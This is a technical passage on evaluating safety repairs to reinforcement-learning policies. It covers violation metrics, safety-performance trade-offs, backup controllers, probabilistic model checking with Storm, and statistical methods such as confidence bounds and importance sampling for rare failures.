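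A policy can also lower its violation rate per opportunity by creating more opportunities. Suppose one robot grasps each cup once and loses its grip one time in ten. Another repeatedly puts the cup down and picks it up, grasping it ten times per task, and loses its grip one time in twenty. The second robot has half the violation rate per grasp but five times as many drops per task. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks of equal complexity, where failed episodes had more triggers than successful ones because failing robots retried, grasped again and bumped into things.

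A rate per opportunity measures how well a policy handles danger, while a rate per episode measures how much harm comes from using it. Avoiding danger is a legitimate way to be safe. A driver who stays off icy roads has fewer crashes without being any better at driving on ice. A comparison before and after a repair therefore needs both rates and the number of opportunities.

### Why safety needs a task measure beside it

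A repair could make the cleaning robot perfectly safe by keeping it on its dock, and the robot would then score perfectly on most of the metrics above. Violations per trigger would be undefined, because the number of triggers would be zero.

Huang and colleagues detect inactivity with a metric they call coverage. They record which safety rules come into force when a human operator demonstrates a task, then calculate the share of those rules that the robot also triggers. A robot that stalls early has low coverage, so its safety score is little evidence of how safely it would perform the rest of the task. A more direct check is to report how much of the task the policy completes.

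Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the written prompt of a robot policy that had completed 43.9 per cent of its tasks and committed a violation in 71.8 per cent of episodes. A short instruction to act conservatively lowered these figures to 26.4 and 69.4 per cent. A longer one, which listed eight categories of hazard, lowered them to 6.9 and 65.1 per cent. The longer instruction reduced unsafe episodes by less than a tenth and completed tasks by more than four-fifths. A developer who reported only the violation rate could present this as a modest improvement, even though the number of unsafe episodes per completed task rose from 1.6 to 9.4.

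Safety does not always reduce performance so much. Tomilin and colleagues plot an episode in which a policy trained without regard to cost reached 33 goals by driving straight through hazards. A policy trained with a cost limit went around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

When safety and performance conflict, the choice of measure can decide which method looks best. Tomilin and colleagues count how often each training method stays within the cost budget, and how often it wins, meaning that it earns the highest reward among the methods within budget. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds costs to the reward as a penalty with an adjustable weight, stayed within budget in 96 per cent of 24 environments but won only two. P3O, which strengthens its penalty when the policy exceeds the budget, stayed within it in only 71 per cent but won eight. A developer who can't check each finished policy should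 choose PPO-Lagrangian, but one who can test them all and discard those over budget may do better with P3O.

The same conflict appears in medicine. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used intensive-care records to simulate patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each policy made 20 treatment decisions over 96 hours, either at regular intervals or at times it chose. Wang and colleagues measured effectiveness with the SOFA score, a scale of organ failure on which lower is better, and safety as the share of time that blood lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L. They trained each policy for an individual patient, a group of similar patients or the whole population. The table gives averages for 70 patients.

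| Trained for | Timing | Mean SOFA | Final SOFA | Safe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | regular | 6.41 | 5.63 | 97.46% |
| Individual | chosen | 6.20 | 5.87 | 95.99% |
| Group | regular | 7.23 | 6.61 | 91.45% |
| Group | chosen | 7.16 | 6.55 | 88.37% |
| Population | regular | 7.96 | 7.34 | 89.15% |
| Population | chosen | 7.45 | 7.28 | 89.40% |

The individual policy that chose its own timing had the best mean SOFA score, but the individual policy with regular timing had more safe time and a better final score. The group policy that chose its own timing ranked third on effectiveness and last on safety. Each policy comes from a single training run, results varied widely between patients, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The table is better evidence that effectiveness and safety measures can rank policies differently than that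 any one policy is less safe.

Average safe time can also hide very unequal risks. For the individual policy with regular timing, the average of 97.46 per cent corresponds to about two and a half unsafe hours per patient. But the standard deviation between patients is 12.65 percentage points. With an average so close to 100, that is possible only if at least one patient spent more than 60 per cent of the time above the lactate limit. Reporting the mean safe time of the worst few per cent of patients would have made this obvious.

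A safety measure may cover only one side of a hazard. In a second *MedGym* test, on ten simulated patients with low blood pressure, the target range was 65 to 80 mmHg, but safe time included any pressure of 65 or more. The group policy with regular timing averaged 81.0 mmHg, just above the range, and had 76.6 per cent safe time. The group policy that chose its own timing averaged 73.3 mmHg, within the range, but had 61.8 per cent safe time. Counting pressure above 80 as unsafe might have reversed their ranking.

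### Violations during training

The results above describe finished policies. Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training separately, because a method can commit many violations in training and still produce a safe policy. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes three measures for the training period. Time-to-safety is how long the policy takes to return to its cost limit after exceeding it. Reward preservation is how much reward it keeps during this recovery. Violation frequency is how often it exceeds the limit during training.

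Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy's mean episode cost over eight rounds of training is 40, 35, 28, 20, 18, 27, 30 and 22. The finished policy is within budget, but it exceeded the budget in five of the eight rounds. It first came within budget in the fourth round, then exceeded it again in the sixth and seventh. If training had stopped one round earlier, the finished policy would have failed the test with a cost of 30.

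Such swings are common in methods that adjust the weight of a cost penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard rule, which changes the weight λ after each round according to how far the mean cost J is from the budget d:

λ ← λ + α(J − d)

The learning rate α controls how much the weight changes each round. If α is 0.01 and the weight starts at zero, it rises to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.28 over the first three rounds above. The penalty is therefore lightest after the first round, when the cost is highest, and heaviest after the third, when the cost is close to the budget. While the cost is under budget, the weight falls, which lets the policy take more risks. *CSPO* adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over its limit, so the policy can recover before the weight has grown.

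For a repair done in a simulator, the measures taken during training mainly indicate whether the result depends on when the developer stopped. On a real machine, violations during training also count against the repair. If a repair causes 24 collisions during training and then prevents one a month, it takes two years to prevent as many collisions as it caused.

### When a backup controller intervenes

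Some systems pair the learned policy with a shield or another backup controller that overrides dangerous actions. A violation count then measures the safety of the pair. If the backup prevents every violation, the count is zero both before and after a repair, even if the backup had to override the original policy in every episode and never has to override the repaired one.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, study repairs to policies of this kind. Their backup replaces an action if, according to its model of the system, no safe sequence of actions could follow it. The aim of the repair is to make these substitutions rare, which suggests a simple metric:

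intervention rate = steps on which the backup changes the action / all steps

Zhou and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. The first retrains the policy on runs where the backup corrected its actions, and repeats this until the backup no longer intervenes. The second also searches for safe runs that stay as close as possible to the original policy's behavior. In a simulated task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit at the top, the original policy took 83.8 steps on average but broke the limit. The first repair took 89.3 steps, and the second took 84.9 with no interventions in its test runs.

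Interventions can also make the system perform worse. Zhou and colleagues put an icy patch on a simulated roundabout, and the original policy slid out of its lane. With the backup, the car returned to the lane, but its average speed dropped from 8.0 to 7.1 metres per second and its lowest speed from 5.2 to 1.2. The policy from the closer repair recovered without help, at an average of 7.9 metres per second. The backup would also be too slow for a real car. It took 0.39 seconds on average to find a safe action, while the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, and it worked here only because the simulator could wait.

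An intervention does not prove that the policy would have caused harm, because a backup with a cautious model steps in early, sometimes when the policy would have recovered by itself. A less cautious backup would lower the intervention rate without making the policy safer, so the original and repaired policies should be compared using the same backup. Running both policies in simulation without the backup would show how many interventions were necessary.

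The intervention rate also covers only the tested conditions. Both repairs removed the need for the backup on the icy roundabout. Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice and ran the repaired policies again. The closer repair kept the car in its lane. The basic repair had taught the policy to steer inwards where the ice used to be, and on the dry road the car briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane.

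## When can the probability of a violation be computed exactly?

A violation rate measured on test episodes varies from one set of episodes to the next. If the environment has a complete mathematical model that is small enough, a developer can instead calculate the probability of a violation using probabilistic model checking. This method takes the model, a fixed policy and a precisely stated requirement, and computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. The calculation involves no sampling, so even a small difference between the original and repaired policies is real if the model is correct.

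### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fixes that choice, the process becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. Researchers call this the policy's induced Markov chain.

Suppose a robot has five states: start, low battery, finished, empty battery and collision. The last three end the episode. From the start, the robot reaches low battery with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes. On low battery, the original policy keeps working, and the robot then either empties its battery or finishes, each with probability 0.5. The repaired policy turns back instead, which returns the robot to the start with probability 0.8, empties the battery with probability 0.1 and causes a collision with probability 0.1.

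Let p(s) be the probability of ever reaching a particular failure state from state s. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, define it by these equations:

- p(s) = 1 if s is the failure state
- p(s) = 0 if the robot cannot reach the failure state from s
- p(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) p(s′) otherwise

The second line deals with cases such as a robot that idles in one state forever. Without it, the equation for that state would be p = p, which any value of p satisfies.

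For an empty battery under the original policy, p(low) = 0.5 and p(start) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Under the repaired policy, p(low) = 0.8 p(start) + 0.1 and p(start) = 0.2 p(low). Substituting the first equation into the second gives p(start) = 0.16 p(start) + 0.02, so p(start) = 0.02 / 0.84, or about 0.024. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 would give only 0.02, which leaves out the episodes where the robot returns to the start and runs low again.

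The equations for a collision under the repaired policy are the same, because turning back also causes a collision with probability 0.1. The original policy never turns back, so it never collides.

| Outcome, from the start | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Empty battery | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Collision | 0 | 0.024 |
| Finished | 0.900 | 0.952 |

The repair reduces the risk of an empty battery by 76 per cent and the risk of any failure by 52 per cent. But if a collision does more than 3.2 times as much harm as an empty battery, the repaired policy does more harm on average than the original, which a developer could not tell from the first row alone.

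### Policies that choose at random

Many policies give each action a probability and then choose at random. The induced chain averages over the actions:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compared this calculation with a shortcut that assumes the policy always takes its most likely action. The shortcut is faster because the policy can then reach fewer states. In two of three simple games, both methods gave the same probability of a collision or of reaching the goal. In the third, where a player climbs a wall and avoids falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full calculation gave 1.

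A collision probability of 1 means that the policy will eventually collide if there is no limit on the length of the game, but its risk over a short game can still be low. For example, a policy with a one in a thousand chance of colliding at every step will eventually collide, yet has only about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within 100 steps.

Both results for the climbing game are correct, but they apply to different policies. If a developer tests the original policy with random choices and the repaired one with its most likely actions, the change in risk may be due entirely to how the actions were chosen rather than to the repair.

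### Stating the requirement

Model checkers accept requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, which combines operators such as "eventually" and "until" with limits on probability. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives two examples for a robot that must reach a goal:

- P(◊ collision) ≤ 0.01: the robot eventually collides with probability at most 0.01.
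- P(¬collision U goal) ≥ 0.99: the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way with probability at least 0.99.

A robot that never leaves its dock meets the first requirement but fails the second, so the second also guards against repairs that make a robot safe by keeping it inactive.

Several recent studies use a program called Storm to compute these probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) provides a tutorial on it. Storm solves the equations numerically, so its results are exact only up to a small numerical error.

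Storm can also compute the best probability any policy could achieve. One of Gross's test environments is a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, where the agent moves in the intended direction only about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822. A policy that already achieves this still fails in nearly one episode in five, but repair cannot raise that probability. The violation rate alone would not show that these failures are unavoidable.

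### Exact results for a cleaning robot

In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker used Storm to measure what happened when they replaced some of a simulated cleaning robot's actions. The state records two dirt levels, the robot's energy, how slippery the floor is and whether the room is blocked. There are nine actions: changing rooms, idling, two ways of charging and five ways of cleaning. For each hazard, the method has four steps:

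1. Build the induced chain from the states that the policy can reach, and compute the probability of the hazard.
2. List the states in which the policy's action can lead directly to the hazard.
3. Replace the action in each of those states.
4. Rebuild the chain with the replacements and compute the probability again.

Gross and Spieker took each replacement action either from the policy's second choice or from GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that also explained what had gone wrong. They gave it either a plain description of the environment or the environment's code in PRISM, a language for modeling probabilistic systems. The table gives the probability of each hazard.

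| Hazard | Original | Plain description | PRISM code | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

Two of the repairs increased the risk they were supposed to reduce. Taking the second choice raised the probability of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.660, and the replacements based on PRISM code more than doubled the probability of idling wrongly, from 0.023 to 0.050. The method replaces an action if any of its possible results, however unlikely, is a violation, but the replacement may not be safer. The poor results that Gross and Spieker reported for PRISM code are mainly in the last row. For running out of energy, the code did nearly as well as the plain description.

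Even the best repair in the table left a 0.406 probability of running out of energy. The method changes only the last action before a violation, which can be too late to prevent it. Gross and Spieker do not report the lowest risk that any policy could achieve, which would show how much of the remaining risk was avoidable.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. The plain description in the table was used for all four hazards. A description written for the energy hazard reduced the risk to 0.265. Gross and Spieker always took the language model's most likely output, so random variation in its answers does not explain the difference. They also reviewed 44 of its explanations for this hazard and judged about three-quarters correct.

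With exact results, a developer can try several prompts and reliably pick the best repair. If the developer chose by test episodes, the chosen repair's low violation rate might be partly luck. But each row of the table appears to cover only the hazard that the repair targeted. It does not show, for example, whether the robot charged wrongly more often after the energy repair, which Storm could have computed from the same chain.

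### Repairing a policy to a risk bound

Pathak and colleagues use the same probabilities to guide the repair. The developer sets a limit λ on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The method computes p(s) for every state and stops if p(start) is at most λ. Otherwise, it follows the most probable path to the unsafe state and looks for a state on that path whose transition probabilities it can adjust. It moves some of that state's transition probability from more dangerous next states to less dangerous ones, recomputes p(s) and checks the limit again. It gives priority to states near the end of the path, because a change there alters the risk of every state before it and could undo repairs already made to those states.

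For a policy that chooses at random, this means taking safer actions more often. Suppose that when its battery is low, the robot turns back with probability q and otherwise continues. If the limit on the risk of an empty battery is 0.05, the repair can stop once q reaches about 0.69. Always turning back would reduce this risk further, to 0.024, but is not needed to meet the limit. At q = 0.69, the risk of a collision is about 0.016.

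Pathak and colleagues prove that each repair step lowers the probability of reaching the unsafe state from at least one state and raises it from none. No set of test episodes could establish this for every state in the model. But if the limit covers only an empty battery, the collision risk can rise by any amount. If it covers both, their total probability cannot rise, but one can still become more likely as the other becomes less likely. The method never reduces a transition probability to zero, so it can make a failure rarer but cannot rule it out.

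An earlier method expressed the risk as a single formula in all the adjustable probabilities and searched for the smallest change to those probabilities that met the limit. According to Pathak and colleagues, this method failed even on very small systems. Their step-by-step method can handle larger ones, but it may not find the smallest change.

Members of the same group have applied model checking to learned robot policies since at least 2013. *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) describes a humanoid robot, the iCub, that learned in simulation to reach for objects close to obstacles. The researchers used model checking to find and correct unsafe behaviour, and report that this was highly effective in limiting its probability. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015), in *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, extended the approach to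 robots that work with people. In *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (2017), they compared several kinds of repair and found their own more effective than comparable methods. But the comparison used artificially generated problems, so it is weak evidence about which repair would work best on a real robot.

### What an exact result depends on

An exact calculation from a wrong model gives a wrong answer. Suppose that turning back on low battery in fact returns the robot to the start only half the time and empties the battery with probability 0.4. The total risk of failure after the repair is then 0.111, slightly higher than the original 0.1, although the old model showed that the repair had halved it. Storm can also work with a range for each transition probability if the developer doesn't know the exact values. Volk and colleagues also cover models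 in which the agent cannot observe the full state.

The result also depends on the requirement. Gross tested six small neural networks as policies for a simulated taxi that has to refuel between jobs. A language model had written their weights directly, without reinforcement learning. All six completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross added a requirement that the taxi never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel, two of the six met it with probability 0. When he tested the networks on three jobs, two of them completed the third with probability 0. The original requirement did not cover anything the taxi did after the second job.

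Start states matter because the calculation covers only what the policy can reach from them. *Enhancing RL Safety*, for example, builds the chain outwards from a start state and leaves out states the policy cannot reach. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that two policies with identical induced chains cannot be told apart by observation. A repair that changes the policy's actions only in unreachable states therefore does not affect the result, but it could matter if the robot started somewhere else. In the battery example, the robot's risk of running empty under the repaired policy is 2.4 per cent from the normal start and 12 per cent if it starts on low battery.

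The taxi is a more extreme example of the difference between reachable and unreachable states. One network met the fuel requirement with probability 1 even though it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states, because its other choices did not affect the result. The language model then edited the network to correct those choices, which raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4 per cent but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One bad action on a route the taxi always takes is enough to cause this. After receiving the new probability and examples of the network's actions, the language model edited the weights again and restored the probability to 1. This happened in only one of six runs, but it shows that the share of optimal actions can be a very poor measure of a repair.

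### Larger policies and larger environments

The model checker uses only the action the policy chooses in each state, not the neural network's internal calculations, so the network's size is not the main limit. The policy for the climbing game, for example, had two layers of 1,024 neurons. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to large language models that choose each action from the current state alone.

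The number of states is a much greater problem. For the climbing game, Gross and Spieker needed 1,313 seconds to build and check a chain of 40,960 states. A model of the game with the same number of states but no policy took 0.4 seconds, so nearly all the time went into combining the policy with the model. The largest model in Gross's 2026 study had 16,496 states.

Realistic environments quickly exceed these numbers. If a robot cleans ten rooms, its state might consist of the room it is in, whether each room is clean or dirty, and one of 21 battery levels. That gives 10 × 2¹⁰ × 21 = 215,040 possible states. With 20 rooms, there are about 440 million. Building only the reachable states reduces the number, but a repair can make new states reachable.

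Gross and Spieker's method also requires states and actions to be discrete, unlike continuous quantities such as an exact position, and the policy to choose each action from the current state alone. A language model could meet these conditions if the state included all the conversation's text so far. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces, texts of only ten pieces would account for about 10⁴⁷ possible states.

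### Models built from recorded episodes

Abstraction reduces the number of states by grouping similar ones together. Some abstractions overestimate what could go wrong, so they give an upper bound on the probability of failure. Gross and Spieker report that existing methods of this kind do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

Bounds prove that a repair reduced the risk only if the repaired policy's upper bound is below a lower bound for the original policy. Otherwise, the upper bound could fall from 0.3 to 0.2 while the true risk rises from 0.05 to 0.1, because the first bound was further from the true risk than the second.

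*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) builds its abstraction from recorded episodes. It sorts the recorded states into groups and estimates the transition probabilities between groups from the data. A second network, which estimates future safety costs, determines which groups count as unsafe. Storm then computes the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe group.

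This result is exact for the abstract model but not for the policy. If the recordings do not include a rare failure, neither does the model. Le and colleagues therefore do not treat the absence of a violation as proof of safety, but they do treat a violation as proof that the policy is unsafe, which seems too strong. If one episode enters a group safely and another leaves it for an unsafe state, the model contains a path joining them, even if the real robot could never follow it.

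Tests of the method covered two simulated navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each. A search that began from risky states and looked for poorly recorded situations found 94 violations in the maze navigation task and 86 in the other navigation task.

Le and colleagues then added a shield that switched to a safer policy when the estimated risk was high. Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search found 63 in the maze and 57 in the other task. A developer relying on Storm's result would have concluded that the repair had removed every violation, but the number the search found fell by only about a third.

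However, the search results are not a reliable count of accidents, because the search records a violation when the risk network's estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not the robot crashes. The search also alters the robot's state as it runs, so it can flag states that the robot would never reach by itself. The shield uses the same risk network, so an error in that network could affect both the repair and its evaluation.

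The result also depends on how the states are grouped. Le and colleagues compared their grouping method with *k*-means, a standard clustering method. With *k*-means, Storm found two violations in one navigation task and none in the maze or in insulin dosing. Le and colleagues attribute this to how well each model matched the policy's actions. Their own model matched the policy in 83 per cent of groups in the first navigation task, compared with 60 per cent for *k*-means. The figures were 51 and 36 per cent in the maze, and 37 and 25 per cent in insulin dosing.

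## How many test episodes are needed when violations are rare?

Most realistic environments are too large to calculate a policy's violation rate exactly, so developers estimate it from test episodes. They need more episodes when violations are rarer. A few hundred give a rough estimate if violations occur in one episode in ten. If violations occur in only one in ten thousand, a few hundred episodes will almost certainly contain none, either before or after a repair.

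### What a test result says about the true rate

Suppose that a test consists of n independent episodes, each with the same probability p of containing a violation. The number of episodes with a violation, K, then has a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. If k episodes contain a violation, the estimate of p is k / n, and the exact 95 per cent confidence interval shows the uncertainty in that estimate. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which the probability of k or more such episodes is 2.5 per cent, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 per cent of tests.

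Suppose the original policy commits violations in 10 of 1,000 episodes and the repaired policy in 5. The intervals are 0.48 to 1.83 per cent and 0.16 to 1.16 per cent, so both policies could have a true rate of 1 per cent. If the repair had made no difference, a gap of five or more violations would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

If the test finds no violations, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The probability of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

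(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3 / n. After 1,000 clean episodes, it is about 0.3 per cent. A policy with a violation rate of 0.29 per cent would pass this test about 5.5 per cent of the time, which is just too often to exclude that rate. (The bound puts the whole 5 per cent at the upper end, because the lower end can only be zero. With 2.5 per cent at each end, it would be 3.7 / n.)

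By the same rule, a developer needs 30,000 episodes without a violation to show that the violation rate is below one in 10,000. If one episode contains a violation, the developer needs about 47,000 episodes in total. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If each mile is an independent trial, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show that the car is worth deploying, and it would have to start the test again after a repair.

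### Comparing two policies

Showing that a repair lowered the rate takes more episodes than finding a few violations. Two numbers describe how reliable a comparison is. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the power is the chance of detecting a real one. For a 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power, the number of episodes needed for each policy is approximately

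n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after the repair. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen level and power.

| Rate before | Rate after | Episodes for each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 |

With only 1,000 episodes for each policy, a comparison would miss the fall in the violation rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent about three times in four. In the first three rows, the test needs enough episodes for the original policy to produce roughly 45 violations and the repaired one half as many, so rarer violations require more episodes. A larger improvement is easier to detect, as the last row shows, although the formula is less accurate when the repaired policy produces only one or two violations.

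These numbers apply to one original policy and one repaired policy. Running both from the same start states can reduce the number of episodes needed. Evaluating the repair method in general also requires accounting for variation between training runs.

### Why steps are not independent trials

A thousand episodes of 200 steps do not amount to 200,000 independent trials, because the steps of an episode share a start state and one bad situation can produce many unsafe steps in a row. Policy B in the earlier example of seven metrics had 20 unsafe steps, all in one of its 100 episodes. Treating its 20,000 steps as independent gives a misleadingly narrow interval of about 0.06 to 0.15 per cent for the violation rate per step. With one violating episode in 100, the exact interval for the rate per episode is 0.03 to 5.4 per cent.

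If ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same episode, m steps from one episode contain about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent steps. For policy B, ρ is about 0.095, so its 20,000 steps contain about as much information as 1,000 independent steps.

Repeated episodes from the same start state raise the same problem. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) ran their walking and driving agents ten times in each test situation because the simulators were not deterministic. They counted a situation as one failure if the agent failed in more than half of the runs, instead of treating the runs as ten separate tests.

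### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the difference. It has four steps:

1. Choose a sampling distribution Q that makes dangerous start conditions more common than they are in the real distribution P.
2. Draw start conditions x from Q and run the policy from each.
3. Give each episode the weight w = P(x) / Q(x).
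4. Add up the weights of the episodes with a violation, and divide by the total number of episodes.

Suppose 1 per cent of a car's trips are on icy roads, and the policy crashes on one icy trip in ten but never on a dry road. Its true crash rate is 0.1 per cent. In 1,000 ordinary trips, only about ten would be icy, and the chance of seeing no crash would be 37 per cent. Suppose a developer instead makes half of the test trips icy.

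| Road | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Test trips | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 50 | 1 |
| Dry | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 1 / 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, which matches the crash rate in use. Without weighting, the estimate would be 5 per cent, which is 50 times too high. An ordinary test would need about 53,000 trips to estimate the rate as precisely.

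### When the sampling distribution is poor

Now suppose that the policy also crashes on one dry trip in 1,000, when the sun is low. Dry trips are so common that this doubles the true crash rate to about 0.2 per cent. The developer doesn't know about the problem and makes 990 of the 1,000 test trips icy. An icy crash now has a weight of about 0.01 and a dry crash a weight of 99.

In 99 tests out of 100, none of the ten dry trips ends in a crash. The 99 or so crashes on icy trips then give an estimate of 0.1 per cent, half the true rate. The confidence interval is about 0.08 to 0.12 per cent, so the estimate looks precise even though the interval excludes the true rate. In the remaining test, a crash on a dry trip raises the estimate to 10 per cent, 50 times too high. The average estimate over many tests is correct, but a developer usually runs only one test.

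Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. It is particularly dangerous after a repair. If the repair stopped every icy crash but caused a crash on one dry trip in 500, the true crash rate would be about 0.2 per cent. A test with 990 icy trips would find no crashes 98 per cent of the time, and the developer would conclude that the repair had worked.

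One precaution is to draw some of the test conditions from the real distribution, P. If half come from P, no weight can exceed 2, so no single crash can dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds the sampling distribution from several simpler ones and tests it on a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of samples.

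### Learned failure predictors

In the car example, the developer knew that ice was dangerous. Uesato and colleagues proposed using the agent's own training to learn which conditions are dangerous. Their failure predictor is a neural network that takes the start conditions of an episode and estimates the probability that the agent will fail.

Uesato and colleagues trained the failure predictor on weaker versions of the agent, because failures of the finished agent can be too rare. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling, typically failed once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of an agent fail more often, and the training log already contains their failures. The log also contains episodes in which the agent added random noise to its actions to explore. The predictor receives the stage of training and the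 amount of noise along with the start conditions, so it can learn how failures depend on all three. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often.

The predictor can rank start states correctly without an estimate of how much safer the finished agent is than the weaker versions. If the finished agent is 100 times less likely to fail from every start state, predictions based on the weaker versions will all be 100 times too high, but the ranking will be the same. The method does depend on the weaker versions failing in similar places to the finished agent.

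To search for a failure, the method draws thousands of random start conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues tested it on the humanoid, which starts in a standing pose and fails by falling, and on a simulated racing car, which starts on a track of a given shape and fails by hitting a wall. With random testing, finding a collision took a median of 1,000 episodes and finding a fall took 110,000. The predictor reduced these numbers to 5 and 33. Across five agents in each domain, the median reduction was 198-fold for collisions and 3,100-fold for falls.

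Savings in time were smaller because the predictor needs training. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

One failure shows that a policy is unsafe, but not how often it fails. Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor to estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. If f(x) is the predicted risk of start condition x, their method accepts a randomly drawn x with probability √f(x), then weights the result in proportion to 1/√f(x) to correct for the uneven sampling. They use the square root because the same start condition can lead to success or failure. A start condition with a 1 per cent risk therefore gets a tenth as many tests as one where failure is certain, whereas sampling in proportion to risk would give it a hundredth as many.

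Random testing needed 11,000 episodes for the car and 510,000 for the humanoid to estimate the true rate within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time. Using the predictor reduced these numbers to 750 and 15,000, or by factors of 14 and 34. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a failure, because it is possible to find failures by testing the same weakness repeatedly, but estimating the rate requires covering all the weaknesses.

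An estimate within a factor of three is also too rough to confirm most repairs. If the true violation rate fell from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent, the estimates before and after the repair could be 0.1 and 0.45 per cent, which would make the repair look harmful. For the humanoid, random testing would need about 5 million episodes per policy to detect that a repair had halved the violation rate.

Uesato and colleagues confirmed that their estimates were accurate by measuring the true rates separately, with 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. A developer who uses importance sampling because random testing would take too many episodes can't check the estimates this way.

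The share of failures in a search is even less informative about the failure rate in use. Biagiola and Tonella tested one driving agent with eight versions of their search, which modifies roads to raise the predicted risk. The agent failed on 2 to 42 of 100 roads, depending on the version, and on about one of 100 random roads. The agent was the same each time, so the differences came from the search. A drop from 42 failures to 10 after a repair could therefore mean that the policy is safer, or only that the search is worse at finding the repaired policy's failures. The developer could weight the results to estimate the failure rate in use only if they knew how likely the search was to generate each road.

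A search can also count the same failure repeatedly. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one search for driving failures produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the training log. The paper therefore counts only failures under conditions that the log does not already record as failing.

Methods that find failures efficiently also cause those failures when they are run on a real machine. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, and instead extrapolates from how close the model comes to failure on each task.

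### Do weaker versions fail in the same places?

The simplest test of this assumption is to replay the conditions in which the agent failed during training. Uesato and colleagues found that this usually worked better than random testing on the humanoid, but for one of the five agents, none of the replayed poses caused a fall. In the racing game, replaying never caused a collision, but the car had trained on harder tracks, so fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test.

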